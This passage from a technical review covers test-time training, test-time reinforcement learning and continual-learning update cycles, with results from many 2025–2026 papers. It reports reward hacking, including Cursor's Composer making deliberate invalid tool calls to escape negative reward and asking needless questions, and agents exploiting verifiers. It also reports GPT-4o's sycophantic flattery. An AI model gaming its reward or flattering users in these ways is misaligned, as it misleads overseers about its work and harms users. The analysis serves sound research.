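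LaCT treats the tokens within a chunk as an unordered set, so it needs window attention to keep track of their order. Ignoring order within a chunk suits images better than text. In the longest experiment, the model processed 128 photographs of a scene, about a million tokens, and rendered the scene from new angles. With 48 images, it processed the input in 1.4 seconds, compared with 16.1 seconds for full attention, at similar quality. Zhang and colleagues also adapted a 14-billion-parameter video model to sequences of 56,000 tokens.

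The language models that used large-chunk updating had 760 million and 3 billion parameters and read texts of 32K tokens. Late in a text, they predicted tokens better than two recurrent designs, gated linear attention and DeltaNet, with the same window attention added. This advantage depended on a large memory and an elaborate optimizer. Large-chunk updating did worse than gated linear attention when it used a simple memory of the same size.

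These fast weights do not seem to work by storing keys and values for later lookup. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, retrained a LaCT language model with the sign of every inner gradient reversed, so that each update made the fast weights *worse* at predicting values from keys. Its perplexity was 16.19, slightly better than the normal version's 16.43. The slow weights had evidently learned to compensate for the reversed sign. Extra gradient steps during use improved the fit to keys and values but made the model's text predictions worse.

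Liu and colleagues also extended the algebra above to fast weights with several layers. The equivalence is looser there, because earlier text changes both the sum the memory holds and how it processes a query. The equivalence also covers only systems that train on keys and values, so it doesn't apply to TTT-E2E. For LaCT, at least, a falling inner loss is weak evidence that the system has learned anything useful.

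### Exact recall

Tandon and colleagues hid a string in a long, unrelated text and tested whether their 3-billion-parameter models could retrieve it. For the easiest kind of string, the success rates in percent were:

| Text length | Full attention | 8K window only | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16K | 100 | 50 | 46 |
| 32K | 100 | 26 | 24 |
| 64K | 100 | 13 | 13 |
| 128K | 99 | 7 | 6 |

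An 8K window covers 6.25 percent of a 128K text. TTT-E2E finds the string about as often as the string falls inside that window, so its fast weights seem to add nothing. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression. A passcode in the middle of a novel does not help predict the rest, so learning to predict the text does not require storing the passcode.

Saka found the same split in models without special training. With a 2K window and a gradient step every 128 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B predicted books better than the frozen model did with a 32K window (a loss of 2.922 against 3.091). But on eight benchmarks, cutting documents down to the window lowered two larger models' scores by 6 to 50 points, and updating the weights on the full document beforehand recovered none of those points. Saka concludes that the weights pick up a document's style and vocabulary. A model may therefore predict the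 text of a long contract well without being able to quote a particular clause.

Training a model to use its fast weights can recover some detail. When Feng and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models from scratch, In-Place TTT raised a sliding-window model's RULER score at 8K from 9.9 to 26.8. Full attention without fast weights scored 38.1. The update rule also affects retrieval. In *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), a 1.3-billion-parameter LaCT model trained on 2K texts retrieved the hidden string every time at 2K, 37.4 percent of the time at 8K and 3 percent at 16K. With a rule that sets separate decay and momentum for each token, the 8K figure was 95.4 percent. No rule can fit unlimited arbitrary details into a fixed-size memory, and *Double-Take* (2026) cites earlier results on the fundamental limits of such memories for copying and retrieval.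 Designers who need exact quotations have to keep some full attention or let the system search the original text.

### Stability and training cost

The one-weight memory can diverge. If the key is 3 instead of 1, the first step takes w from 0 to 3 and the second takes it to −7.5, so its predictions go from 0 to 9 to −22.5 when the right answer is 2. Averaging the gradient over many tokens makes divergence rarer, which is one reason TTT-E2E updates only every 1K tokens. LaCT also rescales the fast weights to a fixed size after every update.

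A slower failure appears when the model learns from text it generated itself. After generating 1K tokens, TTT-E2E takes a gradient step on them, just as it would on a user's document. Tandon and colleagues tried this for 8K generated tokens and found the results reasonable. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) continued to 128K and regularly tested the model on passages from real books. They compared it with a copy that read its own generated text but discarded the resulting updates. Keeping the updates raised the loss on real text by 3.01 in the 125-million-parameter model, 6.00 at 760 million and 0.40 at 3 billion. A rise of 3 means the typical probability given to the correct next token falls about twentyfold. By the end, the smallest model produced almost nothing but repetition.

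The damage comes from the feedback loop. When a frozen copy of the model generated the text and a separate copy learned from it, more than 98 percent of the harm disappeared at the two smaller sizes. Updates on real text still helped. Clearing the fast weights every eight chunks reduced the harm in the smallest model from 3.01 to 0.175, but also removed more than half of the benefit of learning from real text. Mixing in real text worked better when it came often. With 33 real chunks spread evenly among the 105 that the model would otherwise have generated, about 6 percent of the harm remained, compared with about 60 percent when the same number came in bursts. The feedback loop is a serious problem for long-running agents because they produce much of the text they later read.

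Training can also be slow. The outer loop of TTT-E2E has to differentiate through the inner loop's gradient steps, which existing software does slowly. At a context length of 8K, where most pretraining happens, training took 3.4 times as long as with full attention, though at 128K it was 1.2 times as fast. Large chunks reduce the slowdown. At 32K, a 3-billion-parameter LaCT model with its best optimizer trained at 4,300 tokens per second, about the same as full attention (4,100) but well below a plain sliding window (6,400).

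### What stays fixed, and what the reset clears

While TTT-E2E reads, it updates only MLPs in the last quarter of its blocks. Its embeddings, attention layers and normalization layers stay frozen. Each block that is updated also has a second MLP, which stays frozen to protect knowledge from pretraining. In the 760-million-parameter model, about 88 million weights, or 12 percent, can change. In-Place TTT changes one weight matrix in each selected layer. Even with the largest LaCT memory, 60 percent of the model stays frozen.

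The update rule stays fixed too. Developers choose the loss and the chunk size in advance, and training sets the slow weights that turn tokens into keys and values. In LaCT, a text can influence how strongly each token updates the memory, but only through a formula that does not change during use. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) similarly separates a memory that belongs to one sequence from slow parameters trained beforehand to write and use it.

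The fast weights are reset between inputs, much as an adapter trained for one ARC puzzle is discarded before the next. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) specifies that they reset to their learned starting values between sequences. Feng and colleagues restore the pretrained W_down at every document boundary so that information from one document cannot carry over into another.

The fast weights are reset when an input ends, and the operator decides where that is. Skipping the reset can help, as it did with the foggy photographs. Tandon and colleagues describe another case, in which a robot learning from a video stream improved much more without resets. If an assistant handles a month of work as one continuous input, its fast weights are not cleared for a month.

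## Reinforcement learning on a single hard problem

A model can also learn from its own attempts at a problem if a verifier can score them. The model samples a batch of attempts, the verifier scores each one, and a gradient step makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. This process repeats until the budget runs out. The output is the best answer found during the run, so the operator can discard the trained weights afterwards.

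In its basic form, the update is

θ' = θ + (η/N) Σ (r_i − r̄) ∇log p_θ(a_i)

Here p_θ(a_i) is the probability the model gives to attempt a_i, r_i is that attempt's score, and r̄ is the average score of the N attempts. The update makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all N attempts score 0, every term in the sum is 0 and the weights don't change. This is a serious obstacle because nearly every attempt at a hard problem fails.

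### AlphaProof: practising on variants of one theorem

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, gets round the obstacle by practising on variants of the problem, many of them easier. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A 3-billion-parameter network proposes the next step of a proof and estimates how many steps remain, and a search program uses both to explore possible proofs. The network first learns general skills from about 80 million formal problems, which takes roughly 80,000 days of computation on a single TPU, Google's AI chip.

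The program uses test-time training on theorems that a long search fails to prove. A Gemini language model writes variants of the theorem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. It then writes more variants based on the most promising ones, producing hundreds of thousands for each theorem. A specialist copy of the network tries to prove or disprove the theorem and its variants, and trains on the attempts that Lean accepts. Once the copy proves the original theorem, the program stops work on it and all its variants.

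Hubert and colleagues tested the system on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 189 from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition:

| Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved (%) | Putnam problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes, search only | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU hours, search only | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU days, with test-time training | 53.9 | 45.5 |
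| 500 TPU days, with test-time training | 58.3 | 56.1 |

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the weight updates, because 500 TPU days is a thousand times the compute of 12 TPU hours. Between 2 TPU minutes and 12 TPU hours, search alone gained 4 or 5 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, it would reach about 56 percent on the IMO problems and 53 percent on the Putnam at 500 TPU days, not far below the trained versions. Search usually brings diminishing returns, so the real difference is probably larger.

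At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems but neither of the two combinatorics problems. Each solution took two to three days of test-time training. Lean is an unusually strong verifier, and a separate final check confirmed that each proof used only standard axioms. But Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem, so experts translated the competition problems by hand.

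### TTT-Discover: rewarding the best attempt

Many engineering problems have graded scores, so a poor attempt still gets partial credit and the model can practise on the problem itself. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover for such problems. It trains a rank-32 adapter on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 steps. At each step the model makes 512 attempts in eight groups of 64, and each group starts from one earlier solution. A full run includes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

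Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average score, which makes sense for a model that will answer many questions later. Here, one excellent answer is enough, however bad the other 25,599 are. TTT-Discover therefore maximizes

J_β = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the score, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how strongly high scores count. Suppose one model always scores 5, while another scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 5 and 1, so ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the steady model. With β = 1, J is 5 for the steady model and log(0.9 + 0.1e¹⁰), or about 7.7, for the erratic one. With β close to 0, the objective ranks models by their averages again, and as β grows, it ranks them by their best scores.

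A large β makes training unstable early on, while a small one gives almost no signal later, when even a real improvement raises the score only slightly. The program therefore adjusts β as it goes. It chooses which earlier solution s to build on by the highest value of

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best score that any attempt starting from s has reached, and P(s) is larger for solutions whose own scores rank higher. T is the number of times the program has built on an earlier solution, n(s) is the number of those times it used s or one of its descendants, and c is a constant. The second term makes the program more likely to return to solutions it has rarely used.

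Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the results with the best human and AI solutions, and with 25,600 independent attempts by the frozen model:

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Frozen model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
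| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder contest 39, geometry (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58, scheduling (higher) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

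The mathematical results are the easiest to trust. Erdős's problem asks how evenly one can spread the differences between two halves of a set of whole numbers. The answer is a list of 600 values, and anyone can compute the bound it gives. The contest's organizers confirmed the speed-up on TriMul, an operation in the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, but warned that the program's low numerical precision, which the rules allow, could make full workloads unstable. On the noise problem, an evolutionary search with frozen weights scored 0.70, almost the same as TTT-Discover. In a second programming contest, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry.

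For TriMul, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also separated the contributions of training and of reusing earlier solutions, with the same number of attempts throughout. The best running times, in microseconds, were:

| Weights | Starting from scratch each time | Building on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained on the average score | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Trained to favour the best attempts | 5,274 | 1,203 |

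Weight updates achieve almost nothing by themselves. They help a great deal only when the program also builds on earlier solutions and the training objective favours the best attempts. Each result comes from a single run.

### SIA-W: the surrounding program first, the weights second

*SIA-W*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), improves the program around a model, including the prompts, the tools and the code that reads the model's answers, before updating its weights. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the log of each run and rewrites the program. When the scores stop rising, Claude switches to training a rank-32 adapter on gpt-oss-120b and picks the training algorithm itself, which brings the system closer to self-initiated updates. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *SIA*.

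One task was to match descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges. Accuracy began at 13.5 percent, reached 50.0 percent with changes to the program alone, and rose to 70.1 percent with weight updates. The best earlier result was 45.0 percent. However, Hebbar and colleagues rewarded attempts based on the same test cases they used to report accuracy, so 70.1 percent may overstate performance on new cases.

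On TriMul, changes to the program alone gave a running time of 12,483 microseconds, and weight updates cut this to 1,017. But the same base model reached 2,061 microseconds with frozen weights in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiments, so much of this gain probably reflects a weak starting point. The ICML abstract reports a reduction of only 19 percent compared with program changes alone, with gains of 16 percentage points on the legal task and 19 percent on removing noise from single-cell data. In the fuller account, the improvement in noise removal came from two operations that round the estimates to non-negative whole numbers. The earlier program changes never included these operations, although a person could easily have added them by hand.

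*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system that keeps the model's weights frozen and instead improves an external memory during the search. The system beat test-time training on five tasks. On three of them, with the small model Qwen3-8B, it used 82.8 to 84.6 percent less computation than TTT-Discover.

In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train only a small model that suggests changes, while a large frozen model writes the code. On a puzzle about packing irregular shapes, this method scored 91.89, compared with 84.85 when the small model was also frozen and 89.10 for the best human solution. On TriMul, training the small model made much less difference, reducing the runtime from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds.

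### TTRL: a majority vote in place of a verifier

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces test-time reinforcement learning, which needs no verifier. The method samples 64 answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The model then trains on 32 of the 64 answers.

Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the model answers ten times. If six answers are 12, the average reward is 0.6. In the basic update, each of those six gets a weight of +0.4 and each of the others gets −0.6, so the correct answer becomes more likely. Now suppose six answers are 15 and four are 12. The weights are the same, but the update now makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. In the next round, 15 will probably win by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026)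 describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round.

TTRL trains on a set of questions, so it is not strictly a method for one problem. Zuo and colleagues used eight A100 chips to raise the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, rose from 46.7 to 83.4 percent, and training on the true answers did only slightly better. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

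At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37 percent of the questions, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct, because wrong answers tend to differ from each other. Suppose all ten answers to a question are wrong, two of them are 15, and the other eight are all different. The majority answer is 15, so the other eight correctly get a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The high reward accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds, because the only answer the update makes more likely in this case is 15, which is wrong. The benefit probably comes mainly from questions where the majority is right, and extends to the others because the same weights are used for all questions.

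Some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the 3,072-token limit rather than from better mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, a smaller model's average response shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens. Its accuracy rose by 45 points on those questions but by only 17 on the hardest ones.

Later work tries to catch false majorities. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds checks with external tools, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only when agreement is strong. Requiring strong agreement doesn't catch mistakes the model makes consistently, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these can happen on complex reasoning tasks. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) reported that there was still no formal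 account of when majority-vote labels are reliable, and that this was an obstacle to designing these methods well.

### Exploited verifiers and tasks without a score

An automatic verifier can be wrong too, and the loop then trains the model towards whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning before deployment, but the mechanism is the same. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempted software repairs from a set used to train a coding model. Of these, 19.4 percent passed their tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to exploit an early version of a verifier and did so until the researchers added another check.

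*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training with a stronger AI judge reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. The strong judge agreed with a reference panel 92 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 82 percent for the weak one. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an operator can't distinguish correct answers from exploits even with a complete training record of every attempt, score and gradient, unless the record includes some independent information about correctness.

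Searching for one best answer probably makes this worse. If a verifier wrongly gives a top score to one attempt in 10,000, a run of 25,600 attempts will contain two or three false top scores on average. The objective in TTT-Discover gives these attempts the most weight, and the program then builds on them. Hebbar and colleagues see a further risk in SIA. The surrounding program and the weights both adapt to the same fixed verifier, so they can reach a combination that scores well but fails if either changes slightly.

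Testing the final answer on cases the loop never used can expose some of these failures. Jiang and colleagues did this with programs for the Lasso, a statistical method. An earlier AI-discovered program and one of their own each failed two of 15 new cases, while their two best programs passed all 15. Some qualities are harder to test. Eric Sun, who reviewed the single-cell result for Yuksekgonul and colleagues, warned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights.

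TTT-Discover needs a graded score, and many tasks, such as writing a fair summary of a dispute, have no usable score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues name problems with rare or yes-or-no rewards, and problems nobody can verify automatically, as the most important direction for future work. AlphaProof handles yes-or-no rewards because it can generate easier theorems and Lean can check their proofs, which few fields outside mathematics allow.

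### The budget and the stopping rule

Proving one theorem is a bounded goal, like filling the cauldron in Arbital's example, but it doesn't limit how capable the system becomes while pursuing it. AlphaProof solved more problems at 500 TPU days than at 50, and the figures give no reason to think that more compute would stop helping beyond 500. In a task-limited system, the compute budget and the stopping rule therefore have to limit capability.

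AlphaProof can stop when Lean accepts a proof. If it doesn't find one, it runs until its budget is used up. Optimizing a program such as TriMul has no clear endpoint because a faster version might always exist, so TTT-Discover stops after 50 steps, a number its designers chose. An operator could instead apply Arbital's repair for the broomstick to learning by setting a threshold, such as stopping once the program beats the human record of 1,371 microseconds.

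Stopping a run when progress stalls is less dependable. Jiang and colleagues saw improvements resume after long plateaus, and their TriMul run reached its best time at update 25 of 30. An operator who has seen this has a reason to extend the next run, so a budget that people can raise during the job is a weak limit.

### Whether the gains carry over to other problems

Training on one problem can improve a model on others. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a small model trained only on packing circles into a square. On other tasks, its average results were significantly better than the original model's and often matched those of models trained on those tasks. Its best results improved only slightly. Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL training on one benchmark raised scores on the others. These experiments cover closely related tasks, and Hubert and colleagues leave open how well AlphaProof's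 test-time training would extend from competition problems to research mathematics. Still, an operator who keeps the weights after a narrow job may have a more generally capable model than before.

A reset removes that improvement but leaves the answer, which can be useful beyond the original job. The TriMul program from TTT-Discover was also about twice as fast as the best human entry on an older chip, the A100, although training used no speed measurements from that chip. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also entered a second programming contest, on part of the software that runs DeepSeek's language models. A system that solved such a problem for its own software could run faster afterwards, even with its original weights restored.

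## Keeping what is learned from use

When an operator keeps an update instead of resetting the weights, the update usually comes from a repeating cycle, not from the model changing during a conversation. Software logs people's interactions with the current model and turns them into a training signal. A training program updates a copy of the weights, and the operator tests the copy and releases it if it passes. People's reactions to the new version then become the next batch of data.

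Turning interactions into a signal is hard because users rarely say whether an answer was good. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of such a cycle for a coding assistant. The software records an acceptance if the programmer presses Tab to insert a suggestion, and a rejection if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A good suggestion therefore counts as rejected if the programmer takes longer than that to read it.

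The operator also has to decide whether to update one shared model or a separate adapter for each user or customer. A shared model can learn from everyone's experience, but a bad lesson then reaches everyone. With separate adapters, a bad lesson affects only one user or customer, and the adapter is easy to delete. However, each adapter learns from much less data, and an operator with 10,000 customers has 10,000 models to test.

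### Cursor: a new checkpoint every few hours

The code editor Cursor runs the cycle on a shared model. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on accepted and rejected suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

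0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

The training method belongs to the same family as the basic reinforcement learning update for a single hard problem. Its formula is only correct for attempts that come from the current weights, so after each update Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users and collect data on its suggestions before it can take the next training step. At the time of the post, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

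The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost exactly the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement seems to have come from learning when to show nothing, which is useful but much narrower than learning to write better code.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, adjusts all the model's weights, tests for serious regressions, and deploys the checkpoint if the results are good. The company measured the effect with A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users. The share of Composer's edits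 that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delay fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest and close to what the reward measures, so they are weak evidence of improvement at anything else.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate would have fallen steeply if the engineers had not noticed the trend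 in their monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so every exploit becomes a kind of bug report. That is plausible for exploits that annoy people, but users can more easily mistake an unnecessary question for politeness, and they may not complain about a fault they enjoy.

### GPT-4o and the approval of users

An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT introduced a fault of this kind in April 2025. The model became markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the adjustments together weakened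 its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so they were unlikely to reveal that the reward was wrong.

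A rating also captures only how someone feels at the moment of reading. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy hearing that a bad plan is brilliant and regret the plan a month later, after the rating has gone into the training data.

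OpenAI trained a candidate version of GPT-4o, evaluated it and launched it as a discrete release, one of a series of updates since May 2024. The model was not learning live, so a click on the thumbs-up button did not change the model the user was talking to. The episode is therefore evidence about approval as a training signal, and any system that learns from approval could have the same problem, however often it updates.

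The more often a model is updated, the more updates go out before someone notices a problem. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Composer, which runs on five-hour cycles, would complete nine of them in two days.

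### Catastrophic forgetting

Even with a good signal, an update can damage what the model already knows, as the straight-line example showed on a small scale. When a network trains on new material for long enough, its performance on older tasks can drop sharply, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data so that the gradient reflects both. The operator has to keep the old data and spend computation on it at every update. That may be impossible if the data is private, or if another company trained the original model and never published its training data.

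A different remedy penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Suppose a model has learned task A and is now learning task B. In the notation of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), training minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_{A,i})²

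L_B is the ordinary loss on task B. θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_{A,i} is its value after training on task A. F_i measures how important that weight is to task A, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts against learning task B. The sum runs over all the weights. Each term in the sum pulls a weight back towards its old value, and the pull is stronger for weights that are more important to task A.

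The importance value comes from the Fisher information, a statistical measure of sensitivity. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives it as

F_i = E[(∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²]

Here p(y | x, θ) is the probability the model gives to the answer y for the input x, and E is an average over examples. F_i is large when a slight change in weight i greatly alters the probability of the answers. Estimating F_i need not take much computation. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* found that 200 examples were enough for image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

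Suppose that one weight ended task A at 2, that task B alone would move it to 6, and that L_B is ½(θ − 6)². With λ = 1, the combined loss is lowest at

θ = (6 + 2F) / (1 + F)

If the weight is important to task A, with F = 9, it moves only to 2.4. If F is 0.1, it moves to about 5.6, most of the way to the value task B requires.

EWC scores each weight separately, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) also notes that the original paper derived the penalty for just two tasks, and that its suitability for longer sequences is disputed. This is a serious concern for a product that updates several times a day. As each task adds its own penalty, fewer weights remain free to learn anything new.

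Putting new knowledge in separate modules and freezing the old weights avoids that conflict. An operator might train one adapter per task. But the system then has to choose the right module for each input, and it grows with every task.

### Google's sleep framework

Google researchers have combined added modules with practice material that the model generates for itself, in a method they compare to sleep. Google Research announced the method on October 27, 2026, in *The sleep framework*. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in *Language Models Need Sleep*.

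Their network contains a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. One block might update ten times for every update of the next, so it learns quickly but also overwrites its contents quickly. Before each overwrite, the system stops taking new input and goes through a consolidation stage:

1. A program calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small low-rank module to the slower block.
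3. It trains only that module, until a copy of the model with the new fast weights behaves like the model with the old ones.
4. It applies the new fast weights, activates the module and clears any temporary modules in the fast block.

The slower block's existing weights stay frozen during consolidation, which protects what they already store. The model produces the training material itself, so the process doesn't need an archive of user data.

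In the next stage, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model writes practice texts about recent material. A program selects some of them and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each one. It then rewards the model for the texts that improved a copy's test score. Dreaming builds on SEAL, an earlier method in which a model generates its own training data.

One experiment used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The model trained on the passages and then answered questions without seeing them. The percentages of correct answers were:

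| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Sleep, both stages | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Dreaming contributes most of the gain, and the full method beats SEAL by only 2 or 3 points. More than half of the answers are still wrong. The model also trained on all 200 passages in a single run, so the result is only weak evidence about forgetting over many successive updates.

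A translation experiment tests forgetting more directly, by having a model learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages absent from its earlier training. A version that relied on its prompt alone lost most of its gains when it learned both in sequence. With three consolidation stages, the model performed almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting in at least one of the languages. The experiment covered only two languages, which is a very short sequence compared with months of use.

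Consolidation also made models better at reasoning. Qwen3-8B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 73.8 to 79.2 percent, compared with 76.4 percent after a standard form of reinforcement learning. A rule that allowed consolidation on the grounds that it is only memory would therefore also allow some gain in general ability.

Each consolidation uses up extra weights. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building spare modules into the network and unlocking them as needed, which keeps the total size fixed. The slowest block would presumably run out of spare modules eventually, and the operator would then have to enlarge the network or overwrite weights already in use.

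### Small models that adapt to one user

Forgetting is a particular problem for small models that run on a laptop and adapt to their owner, since they have little spare capacity. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained three such models on three tasks in sequence. The models first classified central bank statements by their attitude to interest rates, then answered school science questions, then solved arithmetic problems. Each task had 500 training examples. One adapter accumulated all the changes, with no replay and no reset. The accuracies below are percentages, and the starting figures follow from the gains that Paula and colleagues report:

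| Model | Average on all tasks, start | Average, end | Arithmetic, start | Arithmetic, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4 | 32.0 | 37.1 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0 | 59.1 | 37.1 | 37.9 |

The same procedure left Qwen much better overall and Gemma worse than before any personalization. Gemma's accuracy on the central bank task rose from 22.0 to 54.7 percent with training, but it lost most of that gain to forgetting, dropping to 31.0 percent after the science questions.

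Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at it. Even Qwen fell from 49.0 percent just before that stage to 37.9 percent after it. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to skip the working that had previously led them to correct answers. Forgetting earlier tasks can't explain the drop, because arithmetic was the task they had just been trained on.

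Paula and colleagues also measured how far each model had moved from its original behaviour, using a fixed set of questions that never appeared in training. Their measure, KL divergence, compares the adapted model's probabilities for the next token with the original model's:

KL = Σ p_new log(p_new / p_old)

A divergence of 3 means that the tokens the adapted model produces are typically about 20 times as probable under it as under the original model. Gemma reached 3.0 after the first task, while Qwen and Llama were both below 0.5. An operator who looked only at Gemma's score on that task would have thought the training had succeeded. By the end, Gemma's divergence was 8.0, compared with 3.3 for Qwen and 3.8 for Llama.

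The measure isn't reliable enough to trigger an automatic stop. Across all 18 adapted checkpoints, larger divergence went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68), but the correlation was only −0.29 when the tasks came in reverse order. The tasks were public benchmarks used in place of personal data, and a real user's habits would probably change more gradually.

### Collapse without a reset

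Those small models at least had correct answers to learn from. Image classifiers that adapt during use often have no labels at all, and many of them train on their own confidence. Tent, the method that damaged a language model's medical answers in the comparison by Hu and colleagues, is one of these. It lowers the entropy of each prediction:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

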